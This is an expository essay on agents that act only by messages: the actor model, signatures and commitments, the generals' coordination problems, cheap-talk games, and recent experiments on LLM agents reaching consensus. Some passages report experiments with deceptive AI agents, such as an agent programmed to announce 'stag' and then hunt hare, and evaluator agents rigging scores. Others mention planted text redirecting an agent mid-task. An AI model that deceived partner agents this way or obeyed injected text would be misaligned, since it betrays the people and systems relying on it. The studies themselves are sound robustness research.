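# Agents That Act Only by Sending Messages, and Whether Evidence Can Replace Trust Between Them

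## What it means to act only by messages, and when a message can be believed

A message-only agent is a person or program that can act only by sending messages to others. It cannot open a door or hand over money, but it can send words or data to others, who may then do these things. Computer scientists, economists and cryptographers have studied such agents for about half a century, mostly in separate literatures. The subject now matters more in practice because AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out tasks for a person or company, deal with agents that other companies run and that their customers often cannot inspect.

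People make two claims about agents that act only by sending messages. The first is that they can coordinate, so that strangers connected only by a channel can settle on a plan, run an auction or keep a bargain. The second is that evidence can replace trust. Trust means believing a statement because of who makes it, without being able to check it. Evidence is material that comes with the statement and that the receiver can check without relying on the sender's honesty.

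Some papers claim that evidence can replace trust. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, describe a system in which an AI agent must supply a machine-checkable proof before each action, and they conclude that "the parties no longer need to trust the agent or each other". *The Agent Economy* (2026) goes further and argues that trust between machines has to rest on cryptography, because nobody can shame, jail or fine a program in any meaningful way. But a program has an owner, and Ciliberto and colleagues note that the people or companies behind an agent may remain liable for what it does. The older ways of relying on a stranger are therefore still available, and evidence should be judged by what it adds to them.

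### Why "only messages" is a weaker limit than it sounds

A general who orders an attack acts by sending a message, as does a voter who marks a ballot or a customer who signs a payment instruction for a bank. Soldiers, counting officers and bank clerks do the rest. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010), a survey of how people guard against false information, cites the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between getting an audience to understand an utterance and the further effects on what the audience thinks or does, which he called perlocutionary. A message-only agent can change the world only through these further effects. This way of acting is common. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (Peterson, Miller and Duettmann) describes civilization as largely made up of networks of entities, some human and some software, that make requests of one another.

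The same text from an AI agent can be harmless or consequential depending on where it goes. In Ciliberto and colleagues' running example, a travel agency's AI agent books a room by writing one line that names the hotel, the night and a price of 900 euros. The line would be a suggestion if a person received it, but in their system it is a booking because it goes to a program that can commit the money. Saying that a model "only outputs text" therefore doesn't establish what it can bring about. That depends on who or what receives the text, what those recipients can do, and what it takes to get them to do it.

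### The actor model

Computer science has a formal model of agents that compute and send messages. *A Universal Modular ACTOR Formalism for Artificial Intelligence* (Hewitt, Bishop and Steiger, 1973) proposed treating every part of a program, from a number to a running process, as an "actor" whose behaviour consists entirely of sending messages to actors. For students, it suggested imagining a cooperating society of "little men" who politely ask one another to do things. *Viewing Control Structures as Patterns of Passing Messages* (Hewitt, 1976) used the same image and looked for the conventions of discourse that let a society of experts solve problems.

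In a later statement of the model, *Actor Model of Computation* (Hewitt, 2010), an actor that receives a message can send messages to actors whose addresses it has, create new actors, and decide how to handle the next message. It may have an address because it received it in a message, already knew it, or created that actor. Replies are not guaranteed, and messages may arrive in any order.

Hewitt's example is a bank account, an actor that holds a balance. Other actors can check the balance, deposit or withdraw only by sending the account messages. If a withdrawal exceeds the balance, the account replies with an error. Otherwise it adjusts the balance it will use for the next message. Suppose the account holds €6 and two actors send withdrawals of €1 and €2 at the same moment. Whichever arrives first, €3 remains. If the account held only €2, the first withdrawal to arrive would succeed and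 the other would fail. The account keeps the two senders' actions consistent even though they share no memory and have no direct contact.

Hewitt also hypothesized that actors can directly implement every physically possible computation. If so, restricting agents to messages does not reduce what they can compute.

An actor may be unable to tell whether a message is true. In the 1973 design, every actor has an "intention", a check that the prerequisites for an incoming message hold. Hewitt and colleagues reason about whole systems of actors on the principle that if each actor whose own intention is satisfied sends only messages that satisfy the intentions of their receivers, then everything that follows from an outside request is in order. But this assumes that outsiders also satisfy the intentions of the actors they write to, and a liar may not. The bank account can refuse a withdrawal larger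 than its balance, but it cannot tell from a deposit message alone whether anybody handed over any money. The three authors knew this, and ranked problems "involving intent and trust" as the most important of the unsolved problems of privacy and protection.

### Three reasons to believe a message

A message's claim is the statement that the sender asks the receiver to believe. A receiver can accept the claim for three different reasons: the sender's interests, the sender's reputation, and evidence.

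Interests come first because considering them requires no history with the sender and no equipment. If the sender gains nothing from a false belief, there is little reason to suspect a lie, though the sender may still be mistaken. Sperber and colleagues name two conditions for trusting a sender, competence and benevolence, and stress that both vary with topic and occasion. A friend who usually gives good advice about Japanese prints may give poor advice when she is selling one. When interests diverge and a message costs nothing, binds nobody and cannot be checked, economists call it cheap talk. Interests can also be changed. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025), which compares ways AI agents might come to rely on one another, discusses "stake", collateral that an agent forfeits if it misbehaves, though stake deters only lies that somebody will detect.

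A sender's reputation is its known record, which the receiver uses to estimate how likely the next claim is to be true. Reputation works when the parties expect to meet again, since a lie that helps the sender now may hurt it more later. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) represents reputation as a trust weight between 0 and 1, attached to each message from a neighbouring AI agent. The receiving agent is instructed to follow the highest-ranked neighbours even against a majority. The weight is only as reliable as the record behind it, and Hu and Rong list the standard attacks: one party can pose as many, a party with a bad record can return under a new name, and an agent can behave well while observed and cheat afterwards. Language models add another problem, because planted text can redirect an agent in the middle of a task, even if its record is excellent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent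 Systems* (2026) finds that agents that know nothing of each other and share no governing agreement can rely only on inference from behaviour, which is easy to manipulate.

Evidence shifts attention from the sender to the content. Sperber and colleagues observe that some contents are believable even from an untrustworthy source, such as a logical proof, or a statement in French that the speaker can say a few words of French. Mathematicians rely on this all the time. *Formal proof and trust* describes proofs as a kind of communication between people, who then act on the result by publishing, beginning new research or building a physical object.

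Most arguments fall somewhere between a proof and a bare assertion. Sperber and colleagues adapt a case in which Andy doubts that Steve has a girlfriend, and Barbara replies that Steve has been visiting New York a lot. Andy can judge for himself the inference that frequent visits make a girlfriend likely, but he may have to take Barbara's word for the premise that the visits took place. The same split between an inference that can be checked and a premise that must be trusted also occurs in far more mathematical systems.

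### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Cryptography supplies a few standard tools for evidence, and each of them establishes something narrower than its name suggests.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Anyone can compute it, any change to the file almost certainly changes it, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. A receiver who has the hash can therefore check whether a file that arrives later is the original. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain, uses hashes this way. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that the standard's public registries store only pointers and hashes, while bulky material such as customer feedback is kept elsewhere. A matching hash shows that the feedback file is the one somebody registered, but the feedback in it may still be invented.

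A digital signature shows which key approved a message. The signer keeps one key private and publishes a matching one; only the private key can produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. Hu and Rong note that signing protects a claim in transit, but its truthfulness "remains unverified". This weakens the case in *The Agent Economy* that cryptography can settle both whether a specific agent signed a message and whether it completed the task exactly as specified. A signature shows only that the agent's key approved the message, and the receiver still needs to know whose key it is. Web browsers get that information from certificate issuers such as Let's Encrypt. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports that AI agents have no widely trusted public equivalent yet, although the cryptographic standards exist.

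A cryptographic commitment hides a value now and prevents the sender from changing it later. A simple way to make one is with a hash. A forecaster who wants to prove next year what she predicted today picks a long random string, joins it to her prediction, and publishes the hash of the two together. Next year she reveals both, and anyone can recompute the hash. She cannot swap in a different prediction, because she would need a second input with the same hash. The random string keeps her prediction secret until then. Without it, a reader could hash every plausible prediction and see which one matched. The commitment does not show that the prediction is sensible or true.

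### What each reason is worth in numbers

Bayes' rule gives a way to compare reputation with evidence. In its odds form, it reads:

odds after the message = odds before × (chance of this message if the claim is true ÷ chance of this message if the claim is false)

Suppose a receiver gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. An honest sender asserts the claim exactly when it is true, while a dishonest sender always asserts it. The message is therefore certain to come if the claim is true, but comes only from a dishonest sender if the claim is false. If 80% of senders are honest, a false claim has a 20% chance of being asserted, so the message multiplies the odds by 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5, raising them to 5 to 9, or about 36%. If only 10% are honest, the message multiplies the odds by 1 ÷ 0.9, and the probability rises only from 10% to about 11%.

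A sender can also attach a proof to its message. The party that offers evidence for a claim is the prover, and the party that checks it is the verifier. The soundness error of the check is the greatest chance, per attempt, that any prover can get a false claim accepted. If that error is one in a million, and the sender always has a valid proof when the claim is true, then an accepted proof multiplies the odds that the claim is true by at least a million, to at least about 111,000 to 1.

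| What the receiver gets | Chance of getting it if the claim is false | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion; 80% of senders honest | 20% | about 36% |
| Assertion; 10% of senders honest | 90% | about 11% |
| Accepted proof, soundness error one in a million | at most 0.0001% | above 99.99% |

The last row does not depend on the share of honest senders. To reach 99.99% on assertion alone, the receiver would need a population with at most about one dishonest sender in 90,000.

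The chance of a false claim getting through is per attempt, so a dishonest prover who could try 100,000 times in private, and send only a success, would have nearly a 10% chance of getting one through. The receiver's belief should then be about 54%. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, makes a related point about proofs that depend on coin tosses. Someone who tosses the coins himself may believe such a proof, but someone who sees only a written record of the tosses should not, because the prover may have faked them.

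### What the 99.99% assumes

The calculation assumes that the checker works. A check's trusted base is the people, programs and devices that must work correctly for the check to mean anything. For a machine-checked proof, Pollack includes the checking program, the compiler that translated it, the operating system and the hardware. He proposes rechecking the proof with a checker simple enough to read and understand, and running that checker on several independent platforms, because he finds it incredible that they would all make the same mistake. Programmers have followed the advice to keep the checker simple. In HOL Light, a proof-checking program, the core that implements the axioms and rules has fewer than 500 lines, few enough for people to check by hand, according to Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof*.

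Even a small doubt about the checker matters far more than the soundness error. If there is one chance in a thousand that the checker has a flaw that lets any false claim pass, belief in the example falls from above 99.99% to about 99.1%. Making the soundness error a billion times smaller would not restore the lost confidence. The trusted base in Ciliberto and colleagues also extends beyond a proof checker to include the software that carries out the agent's actions and the descriptions of what each tool does in the world.

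The calculation also assumes that the statement checked is the one the receiver cares about. Pollack separates two questions: whether a file contains a proof, and which theorem it proves. A machine can answer the first. But someone who receives a purported proof of Fermat's last theorem still has to read the formal statement, with its definitions and assumptions, and decide whether it means the same thing as Fermat's last theorem. No machine can decide this, because it requires comparing a formal statement with an informal idea.

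Outside mathematics, the gap is usually wider. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) presents a system that proves that an AI agent's developer ran a particular guardrail (a safety filter) when producing a response, and warns against advertising this as proof that the agent is safe. In the travel contract of Ciliberto and colleagues, the family wants a good hotel, but the agent must prove only that the hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 from an AI model that both sides chose when they signed. If hotels with such a rating suit the family four times out of five, even a flawless proof and a flawless checker leave the family only about 80% sure that the hotel will suit them.

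## Generals who can only send messengers

Computer scientists have two stories about generals who coordinate by messenger. In the older one, all the generals are honest, but the messengers may not arrive. In the later one, every message arrives, but some of the generals lie. Evidence makes a large difference in the later story but none in the older one, where the generals already believe each other.

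### Honest generals and lost messengers

Two divisions of an army are camped on two hilltops, with the enemy in the valley below. They will win if they attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone will lose. Their generals have no plan yet and can communicate only by a messenger, who normally takes an hour to cross but may get lost or captured. Neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will too. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) credits this coordinated attack problem to the computer scientist Jim Gray, who described it in 1978. In the paper's version, the generals still cannot attack even though every messenger gets through that night.

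Suppose General A sends "attack at dawn" and the message arrives. A does not know that it arrived, but he knows that B will not attack without it, so A needs an acknowledgement. B sends one, and it arrives too. B does not know that it arrived, but he knows that A is waiting for it, so B needs an acknowledgement of his acknowledgement. However many messengers they send, the general who sent the last one does not know whether he arrived.

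Halpern and Moses turn this into a proof. If a plan guarantees a joint attack after some number of delivered messages, whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Because the generals must attack together, the other general must then attack even if the message never reaches him, so the last message is unnecessary. The same reasoning applies to each earlier message, until none are left and B must join an attack he has never heard of.

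The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one step to this chain. Once A's first message arrives, B knows the plan. Once B's acknowledgement arrives, A knows that B knows it, but B does not yet know that A knows this.

Halpern and Moses use an old puzzle to show that the extra steps can matter. Alice and Bob both have muddy foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father tells them together that at least one of them is muddy, which both could already see. He then asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. When he asks again, both say yes, because Alice reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and answered yes the first time, and Bob reasons the same way. If the father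 had whispered this to each child without the other noticing, it would have been useless, because Alice would not have known that Bob knew it.

*Common knowledge revisited* presents two theorems by Halpern and Moses about the generals. Under any correct plan, generals who attack must have common knowledge that they are attacking. And where delivery is not guaranteed, anything that becomes common knowledge would have become so without messages. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* adds that even the delivery of a message can never become common knowledge in such a setting.

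### The electronic mail game

Real generals do not insist on certainty, but *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) describes a constructed case in which even a very long chain of acknowledgements is not good enough.

In the generals' terms, and with sample numbers, the game runs as follows. The enemy is strong with 60% probability and weak with 40%. Each general either holds his position or attacks, and the payoffs are:

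| | Both hold | Both attack | Only one attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy strong | 10 each | 0 each | attacker −20, other 0 |
| Enemy weak | 0 each | 10 each | attacker −20, other 0 |

Only General A learns how strong the enemy is. If the enemy is weak, A's computer automatically emails B's. B's computer automatically confirms, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each email has a 10% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops at the first loss. Each general sees only how many emails his own computer sent.

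Suppose A holds whenever the enemy is strong, and B receives no email. Either the enemy is strong (60%), or it is weak and the first email was lost (40% × 10% = 4%). A strong enemy is fifteen times as likely, so B holds.

Now suppose the enemy is weak and A has sent one email but received no confirmation. Either the email was lost (10%), or it arrived and the confirmation was lost (90% × 10% = 9%). The first is slightly more likely, at about 53%, and in that case B is holding. Attacking therefore gives A an expected payoff of at most 0.47 × 10 − 0.53 × 20, or about −5.8. Holding gives him 0, so he holds.

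B faces the same calculation if he has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more. His confirmation probably never arrived, in which case A is holding, so B holds too. The same reasoning applies at each further step, however many emails have arrived. Rubinstein proved that the generals never attack, however small the chance that an email is lost, provided that the chance is not zero and that the harm from attacking alone exceeds the benefit of a joint attack.

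### Attacking without certainty

The automatic confirmations cause the trouble. Suppose the generals switch them off and agree that A will send one email and attack if the enemy is weak, and that B will attack if he receives it. When the enemy is weak, A can expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 from attacking and 0 from holding. B also does best to follow the agreement. The generals now know less about each other than they did with a thousand confirmations, but they coordinate nine times out of ten. With confirmations on, A would hold if no reply came.

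A can improve the odds by sending more messengers at the start. If each has an independent 10% chance of failing, all three of three messengers will fail once in a thousand times, and A's expected payoff rises to 9.97 out of 10. The proof about coordinated attack still holds, because A attacks alone in that one case in a thousand. The proof rules out a guarantee, but a general who won't act without one will almost never act. In practice, it matters more whether the failures are independent, since three messengers are no better than one if the enemy holds the only road.

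Economists have disagreed about how much Rubinstein's game matters. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way, and finds that they can choose the risky action if messages fail rarely enough. It concludes that the communication protocol deserves more attention than the length of the chain of knowledge. Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, shows that coordination still fails with more realistic message timing and in larger groups that meet publicly but never all at once. The problem therefore extends beyond Rubinstein's original game, though a protocol's designer can often avoid it.

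### Three generals, one of them a traitor

The second story comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Lamport later wrote that he "stole the idea of the generals" from the lost-messenger problem because a good story attracts attention. The generals in his first title were Albanian, but he changed it after a colleague pointed out that Albanians outside Albania might object.

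The practical concern was a computer built from several processors that vote on each result. The vote works only if all the healthy processors start from the same input, and a broken sensor can send different readings to different processors. In the story, a commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. A solution has to meet two conditions:

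- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

This time every message arrives unaltered, and the receiver knows who sent it and can tell when an expected message has not come.

With one commander, two lieutenants and unsigned messages, a single traitor makes the problem unsolvable. Suppose first that the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2, a traitor, tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. The second condition requires Lieutenant 1 to attack.

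Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He tells Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 honestly reports, "he said retreat". Lieutenant 1 has received the same two messages as before and cannot tell which of the others is lying, so he must make the same choice and attack. Lieutenant 2 has the same problem with the orders reversed. He has an order to retreat and a report that the commander said attack. He would receive the same messages if the commander were loyal and Lieutenant 1 were lying, so he must retreat. The two loyal lieutenants act differently, which violates the first condition.

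Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, because they have seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. They refer readers to their earlier paper for a rigorous version.

The result extends to larger armies. Suppose six generals could cope with two traitors among them. Then three generals could each play the parts of two of the six, and a single traitor among the three would control only two parts. The three could therefore cope with one traitor, which is impossible. In general, coping with *m* traitors takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals, so that more than two-thirds are loyal. Lamport and colleagues show that reaching even a rough agreement, such as getting the loyal generals to attack within ten minutes of one another, is just as hard.

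### Four generals

With four generals and one traitor, two rounds of unsigned messages are enough. In the first round the commander sends his order to the three lieutenants. In the second, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received. Each then has three reports, one from the commander and two from his colleagues, and obeys the majority.

The table shows how this works in two cases. In one, the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 3 lies about the order. In the other, the commander tells Lieutenants 1 and 2 to attack and Lieutenant 3 to retreat.

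| Traitor | Loyal lieutenant | From the commander | From the other lieutenants | Obeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 3 | 1 | attack | attack, retreat | attack |
| Lieutenant 3 | 2 | attack | attack, retreat | attack |
| Commander | 1 | attack | attack, retreat | attack |
| Commander | 2 | attack | attack, retreat | attack |
| Commander | 3 | retreat | attack, attack | attack |

Lieutenant 1 hears the same thing in both cases, so he still cannot tell whether the commander or Lieutenant 3 is lying, but he no longer needs to know. If the commander is loyal, two of the three reports are honest, so the majority is correct. If the commander is the traitor, all the lieutenants are honest, so they have the same three reports and draw the same conclusion.

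If there may be more than one traitor, a lieutenant can also lie about what another lieutenant told him. So the generals treat each relayed report as a new order and repeat the procedure on it, adding one round for each additional possible traitor. Four generals with one possible traitor exchange nine messages, while seven generals with two possible traitors exchange 156.

The generals can use the same procedure to vote. Each takes a turn as commander and orders the others to count his opinion as his vote, and then everyone follows the majority. Traitors can swing the result only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither decision is clearly bad.

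Each of these generals relies, without checking anything, on the assumption that fewer than a third of the participants are traitors. This assumption can be hard to justify among strangers on an open network, since one party may pose as many participants.

### Signed orders

Three generals can cope with one traitor if they sign their messages, nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter what he signed, and anyone can check the signatures.

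Suppose the commander is the traitor, and sends Lieutenant 1 a signed order to attack and Lieutenant 2 a signed order to retreat. Each lieutenant forwards his order to the other. Each now holds two contradictory orders signed by the commander. A loyal commander would have signed only one, and nobody could have forged the other, so both lieutenants know he is the traitor. They both apply a rule agreed in advance, such as retreating when orders conflict, so they do the same thing.

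If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor instead, he cannot convince Lieutenant 1 that the loyal commander ordered a retreat, because he has no signed order to retreat and cannot forge one. Lieutenant 1 sees only one valid order, which is to attack, and follows it.

Without signatures, Lieutenant 1 could only trust or distrust Lieutenant 2's claim that "the commander told me to retreat." A signed order gives him evidence he can check even if he thinks Lieutenant 2 is a liar. *Consensus as Collapse Policy* (2026) emphasizes this and argues that signatures do more than authenticate the sender, because the generals can pass on conflicting signed statements as evidence.

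The method works for any number of traitors. Each lieutenant who sees an order for the first time adds his signature and forwards it to everyone who has not yet signed it. If there may be up to *m* traitors, this continues for *m* + 1 rounds. A traitor's best hope is to show a second order to one loyal lieutenant in the last round, too late for him to warn the rest. This fails because an order arriving then must carry the signatures of the commander and *m* lieutenants. If the commander is a traitor, at most *m* − 1 lieutenants are, so at least one of the lieutenants who signed is loyal and has already sent the order to everyone else.

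If ten generals use signed messages and eight of them are traitors, the two loyal ones will still act alike after nine rounds. Unsigned messages would work with at most three traitors among the ten. Lamport and colleagues report a proof by Fischer and Lynch that every solution needs message chains this long in the worst case, so the number of rounds cannot be reduced.

The generals must still trust several things besides the signatures. To detect a missing message, a receiver needs a known limit on delivery time and a clock that roughly agrees with the sender's. Lamport and colleagues say that without such clocks or some equivalent, no method works, even against traitors who only stay silent. The generals also need to number their orders so that a traitor can't save yesterday's signed order to attack and present it again today.

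Signatures show who said what, but not whether it is true. A treacherous commander could sign the same order to attack for every lieutenant, knowing that the enemy has prepared an ambush. The lieutenants would compare the signed orders, find no contradiction and march into the ambush, and both conditions for a solution would still hold. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty input device may likewise supply meaningless values to a computer system, and that their method can only ensure that every processor uses the same ones. For important inputs they recommend several separate devices, such as extra radars in a missile defence system, though this helps only if most of the radars are right.

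### Language models as generals

These guarantees apply to generals who follow the procedure exactly. Researchers have recently tested whether AI agents can reach agreement when they talk to each other and decide for themselves how to respond.

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave groups of agents a task with nothing at stake. Each honest agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50. In each round, all agents announce a number and a reason, then vote on whether to stop. A run succeeds if, within 50 rounds, the honest agents all settle on the same number and it was one of their starting numbers. The traitors in this game cannot tell different agents different things, which removes the power that made the original problem hard.

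Even with no traitors, only 41.6% of runs succeeded. An ordinary program could solve that version in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest number announced. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models tested, succeeded in 67.4% of runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded more often than groups of sixteen (46.6% against 33.3%). Telling the agents that there might be traitors, when there were none, lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. When Berdoz and colleagues added real traitors to groups of eight honest agents, success fell further, mostly because the groups ran out of time; they rarely settled on a bad number.

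In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) tried a remedy from the classical theory. They ran a similar game with 15 honest agents built on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, and added traitors that tried to push the numbers up or down. With two traitors, well below the seven that the 3*m* + 1 rule allows here, the agents agreed in only 1 of 10 trials at the standard setting. More rounds did not consistently help.

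Anand and Pappas then put a filter in front of each agent. If there are *m* traitors, the filter removes the *m* highest and *m* lowest numbers before the agent sees the rest. Agreement rose to about 100%. The filter also worked when they set it for six traitors and there were only two or four. With no traitors, the same setting raised agreement from 60% to 100%, so part of the benefit came from giving the agents a narrower range of numbers to choose from. The test favoured the filter because these traitors proposed extreme numbers, which it removes. Anand and Pappas note that a cleverer traitor could propose numbers within the range of the honest agents' numbers.

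All three models in these two studies are small, and the larger Qwen3 model did far better than the smaller one, so the failure rates are weak evidence about the strongest current models. But an agent doesn't need to be good at reaching agreement in conversation if ordinary software can run the procedure for it.

Agreeing on an answer to a real question is harder, because the answers differ in quality and somebody has to judge them. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system in which up to nine worker agents propose answers and separate evaluator agents score them. To simulate traitors, the researchers inserted advertisements and wrong numbers into some workers' answers and had dishonest evaluators give those answers 100 points and honest answers zero.

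Agents can also agree on what another agent said and still be harmed if it was a lie. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) had four agents play a hunting game for five rounds. In each round, every agent broadcasts one word and then chooses to hunt stag or hare. If all four choose stag, each earns 10. If anyone chooses hare, those who chose stag earn nothing. An agent that chooses hare always earns 3. The researchers programmed one agent to say "stag" but always hunt hare.

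The other agents chose stag 98% of the time in the first round and 43% in the second, after they had seen the betrayal. They still chose it 38% of the time in the fifth, even though the liar had made success impossible and hare guaranteed a payoff of 3. Agents built on Mixtral and DeepSeek usually gave up on stag for good, while those built on Qwen and Llama usually kept trying. El Mir and colleagues call these types stable across groups, but GPT-4o gave up in every trial in groups of four and in fewer than half in groups of five and six.

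In the same study, agents also failed to coordinate when none of them was lying. When the researchers told the agents that they could see only their two neighbours' messages, all four hunted stag in 5% of rounds. When the researchers hid the same messages without telling them, all four hunted stag in every round. El Mir and colleagues conjecture that agents who know about the hidden messages start to worry about what the unseen player intends, much as General A worries about a missing confirmation. Knowing about the hidden messages may not explain the whole difference, because the second version of the instructions also left out the number of players. Even when every agent could see every message, the success rate was 70% with the first wording and 100% with the second.

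## An adviser with an interest: talk that cannot be checked

Most advisers fall somewhere between loyal generals, who all want the same outcome, and traitors, who want to wreck it. A defence adviser may want the president to choose a sensible budget, but may favour a slightly larger one than the president does. If the adviser can offer only cheap talk, the president can judge the advice only by the adviser's known interests. Game theorists have worked out how much information the adviser can convey under those conditions.

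### When both sides want the same thing

The philosopher David Lewis studied the easiest case in his 1969 book *Convention*. A sexton watches from a Boston church to see whether British troops set out by land or by sea, then signals with lanterns in the tower. Paul Revere, who sees only the lanterns, must decide which warning to spread. Both men want the warning to be right. If the sexton hangs one lantern for land and two for sea, and Revere reads them that way, neither gains by doing anything else. The opposite code would work just as well. Revere needs no evidence and no record of the sexton's past honesty, because the sexton has nothing to gain from misleading him.

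The two men still need a code, and shared interests don't guarantee one. If the sexton hung one lantern every night, Revere would do best to ignore it, and the sexton would then gain nothing by changing his habit. With three or more routes, they could also get stuck with a code that uses the same signal for some of them.

Lewis's sexton knows the whole answer, but more often each side knows part of it. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two honest agents start from the same probabilities (a common prior) and update them by Bayes' rule, their estimates of something must be equal once those estimates are common knowledge. He did not say how long the agents would have to talk. Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, proved that the conversation need not be absurdly long, though he had suspected it might be.

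In the simplest version, Alice announces her estimate of the chance of some event. Bob updates his own estimate and announces it, Alice updates hers, and so on. To bring their estimates within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, they need on the order of 1/(δε²) messages. Getting within ten percentage points nine times out of ten takes about 1,000 messages. This number doesn't depend on how many facts each of them knows. Each message can be as short as two bits, enough for "high", "medium" or "low".

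The reason is that the square of the latest estimate, averaged over all the situations the two might be in, rises as they exchange announcements but can never exceed 1. After Alice announces her estimate, Bob's new estimate may be above or below hers, but on average it equals hers. This spread raises the mean square by exactly the mean squared gap between Bob's estimates and Alice's. If the two estimates are still more than ε apart with probability δ or more, the rise is at least δε², so this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times.

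People do not talk like this. Suppose Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies with 90%. If they met Aaronson's conditions, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, rather than the 10% or 15% he might offer out of politeness.

The agents may also agree on something useless. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a coin in private and want to know whether the two coins match. Whichever side each of them sees, each estimates a 50% chance of a match. They announce their estimates, find that they agree and stop, although either could have settled the question by saying how their own coin landed. Aaronson studied how quickly agents agree, whether or not they are right, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question under what conditions the agreed estimate is roughly correct.

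Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. Aumann assumed common knowledge, which the generals with unreliable messengers could never reach, but *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves that approximate common knowledge still limits how far apart two estimates can be. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) gives procedures that agents with limited computing power can run. The assumption of a common prior is harder to relax. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, shows that agents who start from different probabilities can still reach agreement, but his bound on the number of messages grows with the number of possible states of the world, which doubles with every extra yes-or-no fact. He also proves that a broad class of procedures cannot avoid this growth. Aaronson's most striking result, that it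 doesn't matter how much the agents know, therefore depends on the agents sharing a prior.

All of these agents report their estimates honestly. An adviser who wants a particular decision may not.

### An adviser with a known bias

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) asked what happens when interests are close but not identical. Suppose the defence adviser's president can choose any budget from 0 to 1. The adviser knows *t*, the level that would be best for her, while she knows only that every level is equally likely. She chooses a budget *y* and suffers a loss of (*y* − *t*)². The adviser's loss is (*y* − *t* − 0.1)², so he always wants 0.1 more than is best for her, and she knows this.

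He cannot usefully tell her an exact figure. If she believed his figures, he would report 0.4 when *t* was 0.3 and get the budget he wanted. If she learned to subtract 0.1, he would add 0.2. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare compares him to an official who favours intervening in a conflict and tells the president only that the conflict is very serious.

Suppose instead that he uses just two words, "low" when *t* is below some cut *c* and "high" when it is above. If she hears "low", she knows that *t* is between 0 and *c*, and her best budget is the midpoint, *c*/2. If she hears "high", it is (1 + *c*)/2. The arrangement lasts only if the adviser wants to switch words exactly at the cut, so the budget he wants there, *c* + 0.1, must lie halfway between the two that he can get:

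*c* + 0.1 = ½ × [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2] = *c*/2 + 0.25

This gives *c* = 0.3, with budgets of 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". When *t* is exactly 0.3, the adviser wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both budgets, so he is indifferent. When *t* is 0.25, he wants 0.35 and would like to exaggerate a little. But saying "high" gets him 0.65, which is 0.30 too much, while truthfully saying "low" gets him 0.15, which is 0.20 too little. He tells the truth because neither message lets him exaggerate only slightly.

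Adding a third word, "medium", would not work. The president always picks the midpoint of the range she hears, so at every cut the adviser's preferred budget must lie halfway between the two neighbouring midpoints. That halfway point is above the cut by a quarter of the difference in length between the upper and lower ranges. It has to be 0.1 above the cut, so each range must be 0.4 longer than the one below it. Three ranges would have lengths of *x*, *x* + 0.4 and *x* + 0.8, which add up to more than 1.2, but the whole scale is only 1 long. Two ranges fit, with lengths of 0.3 and 0.7.

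The adviser cannot avoid this by using a cleverer code. An equilibrium is an arrangement in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. Wolitzky (2024) proves in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT slides on cheap talk, that in every equilibrium the messages divide the scale into ranges like these. Crawford and Sobel published the same theorem in 1982, but some steps in their proof were faulty. Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired them in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*.

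In general, the adviser can credibly send *k* different messages only if the bias is below 1/(2*k*(*k* − 1)). The table shows the most the president can learn. The last column compares her average squared error with what it would be if she had no adviser and always chose 0.5.

| Adviser's bias | Most messages with different meanings | President's error, compared with no advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 0% |
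| 0.01 | 7 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 73% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 100% |

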